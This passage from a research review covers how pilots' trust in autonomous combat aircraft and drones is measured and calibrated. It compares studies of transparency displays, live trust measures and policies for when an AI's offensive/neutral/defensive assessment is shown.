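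Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, found that the timing of an explanation can matter too. Performance improved substantially when instructions explained simple features of an automated aid's algorithm, but not when an accurate confidence measure was shown on every trial. The measure reflected each problem's difficulty, which affected the person as well as the aid. People followed the aid less on difficult problems, apparently because they noticed its rising error rate more than their own. If pilots respond to a D in the same way, some will take over fights that the AI was more likely to win than they were.

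Researchers mean very different things by "transparent" and "opaque". The Army's opaque display still had switches that changed colour to show aviators when the system was proposing a handover. An agent that displayed nothing would be far more opaque. The transparent display also had settings to adjust, which gave aviators more to do. Comparing these two displays therefore provides little evidence about whether a small status symbol is better than a blank space.

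### A letter and an arrow

An O/N/D indicator shows about as much information as the simplest display in most of these experiments. That display showed the agent's plan in Mercado and colleagues' experiment, the robot's status in the squad robot experiment, and coloured switches in the Army's experiment. The studies therefore measure the effect of adding reasons or projections to a basic display, not the benefit of having the basic display.

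A single letter with an arrow probably wouldn't raise workload noticeably. Most studies found no increase even when operators had far more to read, and the Army's aviators reported no extra effort while doing four tasks at once. In the study by Gegoff and colleagues, however, additional information raised workload when the system gave no recommendation, and it didn't significantly improve decisions. The pilot will still spend some time looking at the letter, and may spend more than a designer expects if they keep looking outside to check it.

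Accuracy did improve significantly when the same information accompanied a recommendation, but this benefit wasn't significantly larger than the benefit without one. The study therefore can't establish that the information helps only alongside a recommendation, or that an O/N/D indicator, which recommends nothing, would be of little use. A pilot whose AI is already flying is also somewhere between the two conditions, because the AI has in effect made a choice that the pilot can accept or reject.

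The arrow raises the same problem as the age of RoboLeader's reports. A downward arrow is relevant, but a pilot may not know whether it means the AI is losing, is trading position for speed, or has met a stronger opponent. If the pilot can't tell, the arrow may add doubt without improving the decision. The results of Pharmer and colleagues suggest dealing with this in training, which would take up no space on the helmet display, by teaching pilots how the indicator classifies a position, what period the arrow covers and which threats the calculation leaves out.

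Of these experiments, the one with the Army's panel came closest to testing a trend. The panel's software could plot estimated workload over the previous ten seconds and project it five seconds ahead. But the graph showed the aviator's workload, not an agent's assessment, and it appeared together with the limits and settings, so the experiment can't isolate its effect. Gegoff and colleagues separated information from recommendations, but their fullest display still included everything in the middle one. Neither study shows whether a trend is useful without reasons beside it.

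The Army report's recommendation of opaque displays wouldn't rule out an O/N/D indicator, since a letter that changes colour would be much like the switches in the experiment's opaque condition. The report also advises against "persistent confidence readouts", which would count against SoarTech's continuous win estimate. But the experiment didn't include a readout of the automation's confidence, so that advice goes beyond the report's evidence.

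The handover results may matter more to cockpit design than the panel results. A designer could use a D to return control to the pilot automatically, or to suggest that the pilot take over. Automatic return would resemble the Army's forced condition, in which aviators understood less about what the automation had been doing. It would also give a pilot busy with another task control of an aircraft in a bad position, when the AI might still fly it better.

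## How can too much or too little reliance be detected during a mission?

SoarTech's design would correct a pilot's trust during a fight, so it needs to measure trust as the fight happens. Questionnaires usually come afterwards, when changing the display can no longer help. They also cover a whole flight with one answer. A pilot who trusted the AI too much in the first minute and too little in the second might report moderate trust, which would hide both errors.

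Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues (2025) point out in *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures* that a survey during the mission takes the operator's attention or requires a pause, and a dogfight can't be paused. Researchers have therefore tried to infer trust from what operators do, where they look and how their bodies react, or have cut the questionnaire down to a single number.

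### Other explanations for each signal

Every live measure responds to other things besides trust.

| Measure | Possible sign of low trust | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Taking over | The pilot takes control from the AI | The pilot would fly better from this position, or a safety rule requires it |
| Looking back | The pilot checks the AI often | The fight has become dangerous, or the second task leaves time to spare |
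| Second task | The pilot does it worse | The task has become harder, or the pilot is tired |
| Heart, skin and eye signals | Signs of stress increase | A hard turn, a hot cockpit or fear of the opponent |
| One-number rating | The pilot enters a low number | The pilot is reacting to one recent mistake, or hasn't updated an old rating |

A lack of takeovers can be misleading, because the pilot may trust the AI or may be too busy to step in. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* warns that the same decision to rely on a system can come from very different opinions of it. For example, one pilot may leave the AI flying because they expect it to win, while another may expect it to lose but think they would do even worse.

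Some measures also take too long to become reliable. Suppose a pilot looks at the AI's status every ten seconds on average, at random moments. A 30-second window would contain three looks on average, but about 20% of the time it would contain one or none by chance. Software that treated so few looks as over-trust would often be wrong. A two-minute window would contain 12 looks on average, and chance would produce four or fewer less than 1% of the time. A low count would then be more reliable, but the fight may be over before the two minutes have passed.

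### Measuring trust in live dogfights

Highland and colleagues tried several of these measures in an experiment with nine pilots and nine live-flight scenarios. An AI flew each pilot's aircraft in a dogfight while the pilot monitored it and did a mission commander's task. The researchers recorded the pilots' eye movements, workload and performance on the commander's task.

In one study, researchers derived three possible indicators of trust: whether the pilot disengaged the AI, how much the pilot cross-checked it, and the pilot's workload, which they computed in real time. They compared these indicators with conventional trust ratings. An important strength of the study is that it took place in real flight, so the pilots felt the turns and faced some actual danger.

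Highland and colleagues state that future work must still sort the measured trust into appropriate trust, over-trust and under-trust. Without that step, a system like SoarTech's can't determine whether to raise or lower the pilot's trust, because the same rate of cross-checking can be appropriate or excessive. For example, checking the AI every five seconds may be sensible if it loses half its fights from similar positions, but may waste attention if it wins nearly all of them.

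Workload is probably the hardest of the three indicators to interpret. *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft* (Thompson, 2022) studied how a pilot's workload depends on factors such as the distance between the aircraft, their relative positions and the tasks in the cockpit. If workload rises as an opponent closes in, the pilot may be losing trust in the AI or simply paying attention to the opponent.

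The pilots came from the US Air Force Test Pilot School, which also funded the work. Test pilots learn to look for faults in new aircraft, so they may check an AI more than squadron pilots would. *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (2026) addresses the separate problem of how much checking is right.

### Asking for a single number

With the Continuous Online Numerical Score (CONS), operators rate their trust from 1 (none) to 5 (total) while they work. Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues (2023) introduced the measure in *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments*. Operators pressed one key to raise the rating by a point, another to lower it and a third to confirm it. They could enter a rating at any time, and a prompt flashed 30 seconds after each one. The researchers treated the latest rating as valid until the operator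 changed it.

Twenty-eight people, five of whom had worked as drone pilots or sensor operators, used the score in four 12-minute simulated missions. They directed four or eight drones to find tornado survivors and bring them supplies. The system suggested routes, switching between good and poor ones every three minutes. A poor route might take a drone through smoke or out of the search area. Participants could inspect the suggestions before deciding, or accept or reject a whole set without looking at it. Hartzler and colleagues took accepting a set without looking as a sign of high trust, and rejecting one without looking as a sign of very low trust.

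Acceptance without reading was modestly more common at higher trust ratings. Average trust in the first three minutes was slightly higher when a mission began with good routes (2.98) than when it began with poor ones (2.66). The ratings did not correlate meaningfully with mission performance.

The experiment is a weak test of whether CONS can detect over-reliance, because participants rarely relied on the system blindly. They inspected 81% of the 841 sets of suggestions and accepted only 23 sets unread, fewer than one per person. Hartzler and colleagues think the workload was low enough for people to check almost everything, but a pilot in a dogfight has much less time to check.

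Doubling the number of drones and enlarging the search area didn't measurably change the ratings, although participants found fewer survivors. This suggests a direct question may be less sensitive to workload than a heart sensor. But participants often ignored the prompts until a researcher reminded them aloud. A fighter pilot would have no researcher to give reminders, and would be most likely to skip the question when busiest. Hartzler and colleagues suggest testing a simpler choice between "trust" and "no trust".

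### The same rating in an F-16 simulator

*Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025) tested CONS with 14 military pilots and 14 people with little or no flying experience. Each participant flew an F-16 simulator and directed four uncrewed aircraft against enemy air defences. There were four missions of up to 15 minutes, each with five possible targets, some of them decoys.

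A tablet in the cockpit combined the aircraft's sensor data into a confidence score for each possible target. A score above 80% counted as a recommendation to attack. Participants could check the score by opening the data from each aircraft. The researchers made some scores misleading. In two missions, they also increased workload by having fishing boats turn hostile, so participants had to steer around them. The CONS prompt blinked after 45 seconds without a rating.

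On a five-point scale, trust averaged 3.82 in the two missions that Scielzo and Lin class as having a good system and 2.37 in the two with a bad one. But participants learned from a report after each decision whether they had been right, and the averages gave extra weight to ratings made soon after these reports. The result shows that people can report losing trust once they learn that a system has misled them. Over-trust is most dangerous before they learn this, and a pilot watching a dogfight may not find out until the AI has lost.

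Scielzo and Lin also conclude that the first recommendations in a mission anchored trust, but their evidence is unclear. According to their text, the mission that began well had three good recommendations out of five, while the one that began badly had two, so the missions differed in overall quality as well as order. Their table of missions contradicts the text by listing one of the two "good" missions as having only bad recommendations.

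The tornado experiment is better evidence for such an effect because every mission contained equal amounts of good and poor advice. People were more likely to accept good routes when the mission had begun with good ones. If first impressions last, a pilot's rating may partly reflect how the AI flew several minutes ago, and a display that responded to that rating would be correcting an old problem.

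The F-16 paper's discussion links CONS to performance, but its results show no significant relationship. Scores on a trust questionnaire given after each mission did correlate with how accurately people identified targets (0.41) and how often they followed recommendations (0.48). These correlations don't show that trust improved performance, since better recommendations would raise both trust and performance.

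### Replacing the question with sensors

Ratings can also serve as training data for software that estimates trust from sensors, so that operators no longer have to give them. The heart data from the F-16 study were far from adequate for this. The simulator's metal shell interfered with the wireless wristband, and the researchers lost much of the data. Pilots' heart rates showed a statistically significant change around the reports on their decisions, but it was only about 7% of a standard deviation, too small to reveal what a pilot thinks at a particular moment. *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a review of measurement methods, warns that heart and skin signals are unlikely ever to be more than moderately correlated with trust.

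Combining many signals works better, at least in a laboratory. On four separate days, Rindfuss and colleagues had 12 people check an agent's reports of troop movements in satellite data. The task paused every 45 seconds for a trust rating, 2,304 in all. Their model predicted the ratings from heart, breathing, skin, brain and eye signals, mouse clicks, and personal background. On trials held back from training, it explained about 64% of the variation in the ratings, with a typical error of 13% of the scale.

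The researchers didn't test the model on new people. For each test trial, the training data included the same person's five other trials from that day, so information about that person's usual ratings may have improved the model's predictions. The possible inputs also included people's answers to a question about reliance, which they gave only after each trial, so a live system wouldn't have those answers during a mission.

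These models estimate how high trust is, but Wang, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Eye-Tracking Characteristics*, also tried to detect whether it was too high or too low. Ten participants judged alerts from a system whose reliability the researchers set at 50%, 70%, 80% or 90%. The researchers converted trust ratings and reliability to a scale from 0 to 100. They labelled trust too high if it was more than 1.05 times the reliability and too low if it was less than 0.95 times the reliability.

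One classifier that used only eye movements recognised 88% of cases of under-trust but only 51% of cases of over-trust. It mistook almost all the remaining cases of over-trust for calibrated trust. The labels are also doubtful, because a score of 70 on a trust questionnaire doesn't mean the person expects the system to be right 70% of the time.

A much better detector could still raise many false alarms. Suppose a pilot relies too much on the AI during 5% of the software's checks. If the software detects 80% of these cases and wrongly flags 10% of the others, only about 30% of its warnings will be correct. A pilot who gets more than two false warnings for every correct one may soon ignore them all.

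Another approach is to ask supervisors about their trust less often and use a model to estimate how it changes between reports. In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025) built such a model using data from 51 participants. The model lets trust respond differently to good and bad performance, so a failure can lower trust more than a success raises it.

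### Stated trust and actual use

Even a perfect estimate of how much trust operators would report might not predict what they do. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, a US Army report by Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), examined the connection between trust and behavior. Seventeen Army aviators, averaging about 2,190 flight hours, did four simulated cockpit tasks at once in four trials of about five minutes each. The tasks closely resembled those in the Army experiment by Vogl and colleagues.

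The aviators could switch on automation for any task at any time, or accept a prompt that appeared when their performance dropped. The automation's target accuracy was 70% in two trials and 90% in the other two. Before the trials, the aviators filled out a questionnaire on their general readiness to trust automation. After each trial, they completed a 12-item checklist about the automation they had just used.

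Aviators who were readier to trust automation in general also reported more trust after the trials. But neither questionnaire predicted how long they left the automation on, whether they switched it on themselves or whether they accepted a prompt. The kind of task was a better guide:

| Task | Trials in which aviators switched on automation unprompted, out of 68 |
|---|---|
| Managing fuel | 59 |
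| Tracking a target | 51 |
| Using the radio | 25 |
| Monitoring warning lights | 24 |

Ranes and colleagues suggest that aviators handed over the fuel and tracking tasks because these need continuous attention. Software that inferred trust from use would wrongly rate the aviators' trust in the automation as higher for fuel than for the radio. Workload averaged 20.8 when aviators accepted a prompt and 15.9 when they didn't, so a busy pilot who accepts help may trust it no more than before.

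Aviators who used the automation more scored better but didn't report lower workload, perhaps because they kept monitoring the automation. This is another reason to be careful about treating workload as a sign of trust.

Aviators also kept the automation on longer when they had switched it on themselves. The report attributes this to their sense of control, but timing could explain it more simply. Prompts appeared only after performance had dropped, so an aviator who waited for one may have had less of the trial left to use the automation.

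With 17 people, the experiment could reliably detect only a strong correlation, roughly 0.6 or more, between general readiness to trust and behaviour, so it may have missed a weaker one. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* finds that trust and reliance generally rise together, although the strength of the relationship varies widely.

The aviators used the automation about equally whether its target accuracy was 70% or 90%. Ranes and colleagues think the aviators may have considered both levels good enough. The report doesn't compare the automation's performance with how well each aviator would have done by hand, so its measure of reliance can't distinguish appropriate use from overuse.

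### One unreliable drone among several

Misplaced trust is harder to detect when a pilot supervises several agents. Mator and Piper describe two theories in *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*. People may judge each agent by its own reliability (*component-specific trust*), or one agent's mistakes may lower their trust in the others too (*system-wide trust*).

Dolan (2024) reports in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* that Mator, Joseph Lyons and colleagues tested this with 13 experienced fighter pilots. Each pilot supervised four drones in a realistic cockpit simulator across six scenarios. In four scenarios, one drone made errors, which Mator and Piper's slides describe as lagging behind the formation before recovering. If the pilot didn't report an error within 20 seconds, a controller pointed it out over the headset. At the end of each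 scenario, the pilot chose one drone to strike a ground target.

The unreliable drone did not significantly reduce trust in the reliable ones, though pilots reported a higher workload when dealing with it. Giving the drones different names and suggesting that their abilities differed had no detectable effect. Lyons cautioned that this was one small study that needs replication.

Other studies have found the opposite. In Jackson's *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment* (2026), participants monitored two drones while managing a collision avoidance aid. When one drone was unreliable, participants trusted and used the other less, even though it was perfectly reliable. *The Effect of Asset Degradation on Trust in Swarms* also found evidence of this system-wide trust in robot swarms.

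Experience or the task may explain the difference. The fighter pilots saw a brief, visible error, and someone told them if they missed it. People who are less sure which drone failed might blame the whole group. People also vary. Purdue University's *New Paper on Individual Trust Bias Published in Human Factors* (2026) describes a study by Chung and Yang in which some participants judged each agent separately, some let their opinion of one pull their opinion of the other in the same direction, and some exaggerated the contrast between them. The second pattern was more common than the third.

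These results matter for a display that shows several agents' assessments side by side. If three drones show O and one shows D, the pilot may think the fourth is unreliable when it is only in a bad position. Placing each letter beside its drone on the map, with a separate mark for faults, would make this mistake less likely.

Operators are sometimes right to trust the whole group less after one drone makes an error. If four drones run the same software and one mistakes a decoy for a target, the others may make the same mistake. But an error caused by one drone's damaged sensor is weak evidence about the others. A fault mark should indicate whether the problem could affect the whole group. Researchers would also need a trust rating for each drone, since a single rating of 3 could mean moderate trust in all four or high trust in three and none in the fourth.

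### The agent's chance and the operator's

The measures so far describe only the operator. To detect misplaced reliance, software also needs estimates of the agent's and the operator's chances of success from the current position. Wang and colleagues compared trust only with the system's reliability. If an AI had a 40% chance of winning, their method would label the pilot's trust the same way whether the pilot's own chance was 30% or 60%, although taking over would improve the odds only at 60%. Hartzler and colleagues recommend also recording people's confidence in themselves. This would help explain their choices, but a confident pilot may still be less likely to win than the AI.

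The cockpit computer always records who is flying. With good estimates of the AI's and the pilot's chances, it could detect misplaced reliance without measuring trust. Live measures would then help find the cause. A pilot who hasn't looked at the display since it changed to D may need an alert. A pilot who has looked and still leaves the AI flying may overestimate the AI or underestimate themselves, and another alert about the D would correct neither mistake.

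The pilot may also have information that the computer lacks. If the estimates favour the AI but the pilot takes over, the pilot may have seen a second opponent that the sensors missed. A system that automatically treated this as under-trust would encourage the pilot to hand control back to an AI that is unaware of the second opponent.

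## Should the assessment be shown always, on request or only when it matters?

A pilot with a crowded helmet display and a second task can't read everything an AI could report, so the designer has to decide when to show the assessment. It can stay on throughout the fight, open when the pilot asks for it, or appear when it passes a threshold or when the pilot seems to be relying on the AI too much or too little.

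| Policy | What the operator gains | What the operator can miss | What the system must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always on | A view of every change, including a slow decline | Any change, once the display has become part of the background | The assessment, and whether its data are current |
| On request | A clear view, and detail when there is time to read it | Changes that the operator had no reason to ask about | The assessment and the reasons for it |
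| Past a threshold | A prompt when something may need action | A decline that stops just short of the threshold | Where to put the threshold |
| When reliance looks wrong | Few interruptions, each about a likely mistake | Mistakes that the software fails to detect | Who is in control, and both the agent's and the operator's chances of success |

### The pothole experiment

Fukuchi and Yamada (2023), in *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction*, worry that constantly displayed information can annoy people and that people may stop paying attention to it. Their evidence for the second worry is the drone experiment by Okamura and Yamada.

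Okamura and Yamada recruited 194 people online. Each steered a simulated drone along a route with 30 checkpoints and had 8.5 minutes to inspect 22 of them for potholes. At each checkpoint, participants pressed "Auto" to let the drone inspect it or "Manual" to judge the picture themselves. The researchers told them that people were about 75% accurate when inspecting manually, and that the drone was very reliable but could be affected by the weather. The analysis covers the 116 people who inspected at least 15 checkpoints. The other 78 strayed too far from the route to finish in time.

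The weather was good for the first six checkpoints, and then a thunderstorm cut the drone's accuracy from 90% to 50%. A gauge showed everyone its current reliability. Four of the five groups also received a cue when the software detected over-trust:

- a red warning triangle
- a tone that fell from 400 to 250 hertz
- a speech balloon reading "This choice might not be a good idea"
- an animated picture of the drone with cartoon eyes

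The software inferred over-trust from the buttons people pressed. Pressing "Auto" during the storm counted as a mistake. The cue appeared just after the press if the participant had made the same mistake at either of the previous two checkpoints. This method needs no questionnaire or sensor, but it requires knowing beforehand that the person is better than the drone. That was true here, since people who inspected by hand in the storm got 86% right.

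The table shows the results for the first six checkpoints and for the 10th to 15th, which were in the storm.

| Cue | People | Chose manual, good weather | Chose manual, storm | Correct results, storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Warning triangle | 18 | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 22 | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Written message | 29 | 17% | 63% | 72% |
| Cartoon eyes | 19 | 20% | 37% | 62% |

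Manual inspection rose significantly in all four groups with cues, but not in the group with only the gauge. But during the storm, only the group with the written message inspected by hand significantly more often than the gauge-only group. Taylor's more generous summary is that any kind of cue improved trust calibration.

The written message probably worked best because it referred to the choice the person had just made. A triangle only shows that something is wrong, and the person has to work out what. People who saw the message were also significantly better at telling roads with potholes from roads without them (a d′ of 0.92, against 0.38 without a cue). The share of correct results didn't differ significantly between the groups, though it was 12 percentage points higher with the message than without a cue. That is a little under half of the 26 points the group without a cue would have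 gained if everyone had worked by hand and got 86% right.

The cues also came late. The published algorithm allows a first cue at the eighth checkpoint, the results include cues at the ninth, and according to the text they began at the tenth. At the pace the researchers expected, these checkpoints would come roughly 30, 50 and 70 seconds after the storm began, by which time a dogfight could be over.

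The experiment also can't show that detecting over-trust made the message effective, because no group saw the same message as soon as the storm began, regardless of their behaviour. Such a warning would follow the threshold policy, and it might have worked just as well and half a minute sooner. The results support interrupting people with a clear message when a gauge isn't enough, but they don't show whether the timing should depend on the operator's behaviour.

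### Changing conditions and a moving drone

*Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Cooperation* (Okamura, 2020) repeated the pothole task with 70 new participants and used the written message for under-trust as well as over-trust. Some participants had good weather, then a storm, then good weather again. The rest had a storm, then good weather, then another storm. Each period lasted eight checkpoints.

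In the good-storm-good sequence, people who received messages chose manual inspection 19% of the time, then 50%, then 22%. Those without messages barely changed, at 23%, 28% and 26%. In the reverse sequence, people with messages went from 45% to 22% and then 71%, while those without them went from 46% to 32% and then 63%. So when the storm returned in the third period, people without messages also chose manual inspection more often. Okamura suggests that 16 checkpoints were enough for them to learn how the weather affected the drone. The messages may therefore have sped up learning that would have happened anyway, which is still useful if mistakes during that learning have serious consequences.

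The evidence that messages improved performance is weaker. Okamura tested for changes within each group but didn't compare the groups. During the storm in the good-storm-good sequence, d′ was slightly higher with messages (1.25) than without (1.12).

A third experiment was closer to supervising an aircraft. Thirty-two people kept a drone on a 10-kilometre course. An autopilot steered unless the participant pressed an arrow key, which gave them control for 1.5 seconds. Every 0.12 seconds, the software recorded who was steering. It classed a participant as relying on the autopilot if the autopilot had steered for more than half of the last 12 seconds. People steered better than the autopilot in the storm and worse in good weather. A message appeared when someone was using the worse option for the conditions. Its wording was indirect so that people would think again instead of simply obeying.

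People with messages steered by hand 51% of the time before the storm, 74% during it and 48% afterwards. Without messages, the figures were 67%, 69% and 57%, with no significant change. The drone's average distance from the centre of the course was 2.39 metres with messages and 3.51 metres without, a difference that was not quite significant (p = 0.06). The autopilot alone averaged 2.72 metres, which was better than people did without messages, although this difference wasn't significant either.

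Many participants took over too readily. In a questionnaire, 40% said they had taken control when they thought the drone was about to leave the course. They seem to have reacted more to the drone's movements than to the gauge, which showed that the autopilot was reliable. A pilot might similarly interrupt an AI that gives up position to gain speed, even if its win estimate stays high.

The 12-second window would be too slow for a fight. If a participant had left the autopilot on and then taken over the instant the storm began, the software would still have classed them as relying on the autopilot for the next six seconds, and the message would have questioned a choice they had already reversed. A shorter window would reduce this delay, but the software might then misclassify a brief correction as a decision to take over.

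None of these participants had a second task. For operators who do, Okamura and Yamada suggest multiplying the person's chance of success by a factor γ, which is set below 1 if the person has reasons to avoid doing the main task by hand. Suppose a pilot would win 60% of fights from a given position but would have to stop directing four drones to take over. With γ at 0.7, the pilot's adjusted chance is 42%, so the software would not suggest taking over from an AI with a 50% chance. Choosing γ means deciding how much the drones' mission is worth compared with the fight, which is a commander's decision. The right value could change during a flight.

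### Predicting whether a cue will help

Fukuchi and Yamada criticise the method of counting recent mistakes because it ignores what the person has learned. Someone who has just watched an AI fail at one kind of task will probably trust it less on similar tasks and may not need a warning. Their alternative, Pred-RC, uses a neural network trained on other people's choices. From a person's history with the AI, it predicts the probability that they will give the AI the next task, once with a cue (r_with) and once without (r_without). It then compares both predictions with p, the AI's probability of success:

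- Gap without a cue = |r_without − p|
- Gap with a cue = |r_with − p|

The paper's explanation implies that the cue should appear if it would shrink the gap by more than a set amount, although the printed formula reverses the inequality. Suppose the AI has a 30% chance, and the network predicts that a pilot will leave it in control with probability 0.8 without a cue and 0.5 with one. The cue would cut the gap between the pilot's probability and the AI's chance from 0.5 to 0.2, so it is probably worth showing. If the predicted probability without a cue were already 0.35, the cue could narrow the gap by at most 0.05, and the display could leave it out.

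The test used distorted images of letters and digits, like those websites use to block bots. People decided whether to read each of 60 images themselves or leave it to an AI that was right half the time. The cue was the AI's confidence. The researchers trained the network on 151 people's choices, and it predicted choices with up to 82% accuracy. When the software left out cues at random, people's choices got worse as the number of cues fell. When Pred-RC selected the cues for 52 new people, leaving some out had little effect (p = 0.007 for the difference between the two patterns). The people who saw randomly selected cues came from the earlier training study, so the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two methods.

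This is the best evidence that a display can omit cues some of the time without making decisions worse. But Pred-RC tries to make the probability of relying on the AI equal to the AI's probability of success, which is the wrong target for a pilot. If the AI has a 60% chance of winning and the pilot has 50%, the pilot should leave the AI in control every time, not in 60% of such fights. Students in the radar experiment by Spain and Bliss lost accuracy in much the same way, by matching their answers to the displayed percentage. A version for pilots would have to predict whether a cue makes the pilot more likely to make the better choice, which again requires knowing the pilot's own chance of winning.

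It would also need a lot of data. The 151 people made about 9,000 choices in total, but pilots make far fewer takeover decisions. The experiments so far in this section all come from Yamada's group, so independent replications with trained operators would be particularly useful.

### A test in live flight

The study closest to the dogfight case directed pilots' attention. In *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, published in January 2026 and partly funded by ACE, Kyle Smith of Edwards Air Force Base and Thomas Schnell of the University of Iowa tested pilots during real air combat manoeuvres in which an AI appeared to control the aircraft, though its control was simulated. The pilots did non-flying tasks related to the combat scenario, with and without an "attention calibration system". The researchers measured the pilots' gaze, head movements, workload, task performance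 and trust.

With the system, overall task performance and trust went up and workload went down. This is encouraging because added prompts could easily have increased workload, and because the pilots felt real manoeuvres. The abstract gives no effect sizes or number of pilots. It also doesn't describe what information the system gave the pilots or when, so we can't tell which display policy was responsible.

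The higher trust is also hard to interpret, because it was an improvement only if the pilots had trusted the AI too little before. The measures listed in the abstract don't include whether pilots took over at the right moments. A pilot could do better on the second task by watching the AI less, which would be dangerous if the AI was about to lose. The study supports further work on guiding pilots' attention, but it doesn't settle whether an O/N/D indicator should always be on.

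### Plans by default, reasons on request

A designer can also apply different policies to different kinds of information. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* proposes this for Agent Mallard, a program that plans safe paths for aircraft following fixed routes. Every few seconds, Mallard checks its plans by simulating up to an hour of future traffic, including what would happen if radio contact failed.

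During routine work, controllers would see the planned paths, the points where Mallard is expected to issue instructions, the instructions ready for review, and conflict alerts with suggested solutions. Mallard's reasoning would stay hidden until a controller asked to see how it classified a conflict, which strategy it chose from a ranked list, and how the plans changed as a result. Controllers could also replay these steps during training or when reviewing a decision. The designers think showing the reasoning during routine work would add unnecessary mental effort.

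The researchers have built prototypes of both views but have not tested them with controllers. British controllers and instructors reviewed Mallard's logic and found it broadly similar to their own reasoning, but this isn't evidence that the displays work. The designers' open questions include how much information to show and how controllers should overrule the agent.

Controllers also have more time to ask than pilots do. In the published example, the display shows a conflict about 13 minutes ahead, whereas a pilot in a dogfight may have only a few seconds. A pilot who trusts the AI too much is unlikely to ask at all. Showing information on request therefore works better for the reasons behind an assessment than for the assessment itself. The Army report on cockpit automation similarly suggested transparent displays on request to explain the automation's behaviour.

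Mallard's response to failure may be a better model for air combat. If it can't find a safe plan, it alerts the controllers and simultaneously sends the two aircraft to unoccupied altitudes, which gives the controllers time to respond. A fighter AI might start a defensive turn or try to leave the fight as it warns the pilot, though the opponent may prevent either.

### Showing a warning only when the AI is defensive

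Some of the pilots who tried SoarTech's prototype wanted to see the O/N/D indicator only when the AI was defensive. Hiding the O and N, which often need no action, would keep the helmet display clear. It would also make the D more noticeable, since a symbol that appears suddenly attracts more attention than a letter that changes.

The drawback is that an empty space is ambiguous. It could mean the AI is in a good position, has stopped producing assessments, or has a failed display. These failures may be most likely when the pilot most needs the warning, because an AI that loses sight of an opponent behind it may have no basis for showing D. An enemy could also suppress the assessment. Lebiere and colleagues describe removing the information that operators use to judge an automated system as one way to attack it. An always-on indicator would lose its letter in such an attack, but an indicator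 that was already blank would look the same as before.

A designer can solve much of this problem by keeping a faint frame on the screen while the assessment is up to date and crossing it out when the data are missing or old. The frame would take up some of the space the pilots wanted to save, but they would need to read it only when it changes.

A warning at the threshold also gives the pilot less time than a visible decline. Take the display from the earlier example, with a one-second filter, a D that appears when the smoothed score falls below 0.35, and an arrow based on a four-second window. If the AI's score falls from 0.65 by 0.06 a second, the pilot would have these times to react:

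| First sign of trouble | When it appears | If the pilot then takes control in 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Downward arrow | 3.0 s | At 8.0 s, with the score at 0.17 |
| Letter D | 6.0 s | At 11.0 s, with the score already at 0 |

A display that shows nothing until D would give the pilot three seconds less to react, and in this example those seconds determine whether the position can still be saved. Raising the threshold would make the D appear earlier but also produce more warnings about fights that the AI was going to recover from.

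People learn to ignore such warnings if they see too many. Lebiere and colleagues cite a study of anaesthesia in which staff ignored many alarms they thought were false, and so risked ignoring a real one. Pilots may come to ignore a D even if it is always accurate. Suppose an AI becomes defensive in 40 of 100 fights, but the pilot would improve the outcome by taking over in only four of those 40. All 40 warnings would be right about the AI's position, but 36 would give the pilot no reason to take over.

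*Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* (Jackson, Sato and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier studies found misses and false alarms to have unequal effects on two behaviours. These are usually called compliance, which means acting when a warning appears, and reliance, which here has the narrower sense of carrying on when no warning appears. The paper suggests that the cause might be a loss of trust, or simply that one kind of error is easier to notice. On a display that is normally blank, pilots would easily notice a false D but would not notice a missing one until the fight went wrong, so they could become too sceptical of the D and remain too comfortable with the blank display.

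A better answer to the pilots' request may be to keep the letter and arrow visible but dim, and brighten them when the AI becomes defensive or its position is worsening quickly. The German drone display similarly uses grey icons for normal items and coloured ones for problems. An alarm could sound only when the pilot would clearly do better than the AI. These alarms would also be the most likely to be right, because a large advantage is easier to establish than a small one. This combination is untested. People in the pothole experiment seem to have ignored the gauge, so a trial would have to check that pilots don't stop noticing the dim letter.

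### May a display try to lower trust?

*How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026) argues against working only to increase trust, because too much can expose people to unnecessary danger. Designers often treat more trust as a success, but on this view a display may rightly lower an operator's trust if the agent doesn't deserve it. A pilot would surely want to know if they were about to lose a fight they could have won.

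An accurate D (defensive) may lower a pilot's trust, and that is acceptable. Showing D when the AI's assessment is neutral, because the software has classed the pilot as too relaxed, would be deceptive. The letter would then depend partly on the pilot's state of mind, so the pilot couldn't use it to judge the fight.

Showing accurate estimates selectively can also mislead. Suppose an AI's win estimates average 60%, but the software shows them to an over-trusting pilot only when they are below 40%. The pilot might see estimates that average 25% and conclude that the AI usually loses. In the memory model by Lebiere and colleagues, recent and repeated experiences have the most influence, so a series of low estimates could turn over-trust into under-trust. An always-on display avoids this bias, as does a warning that includes the AI's usual record.

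Software can also try to change trust through the agent's behaviour. Fukuchi and Yamada describe a robot that earned people's trust by doing an easier task first, but trust gained in this way may be too high for the harder task that follows. *CRiDiT* (2026) is a test system for AI products built on language models. When the person's estimated trust differs from the machine's estimated trustworthiness by more than a threshold, it warns the person and gives the language model an additional instruction. The designers recommend a lower threshold when the risks are higher, though this also brings more false warnings. In a fighter, changing how the AI flies in order to influence the pilot would be hard to justify, since the manoeuvres should depend on the opponent.

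The written message in the pothole experiment avoided many of these problems because it questioned a choice and didn't tell the person how much to trust the drone. Such a message can be right even if the pilot judges the AI perfectly and their only mistake is underestimating their own ability. It would be more useful with a reason the pilot can check, such as "AI has lost sight of opponent". A pilot who can see the opponent would then have a reason to take over, while one who can't would know that taking over may not help.
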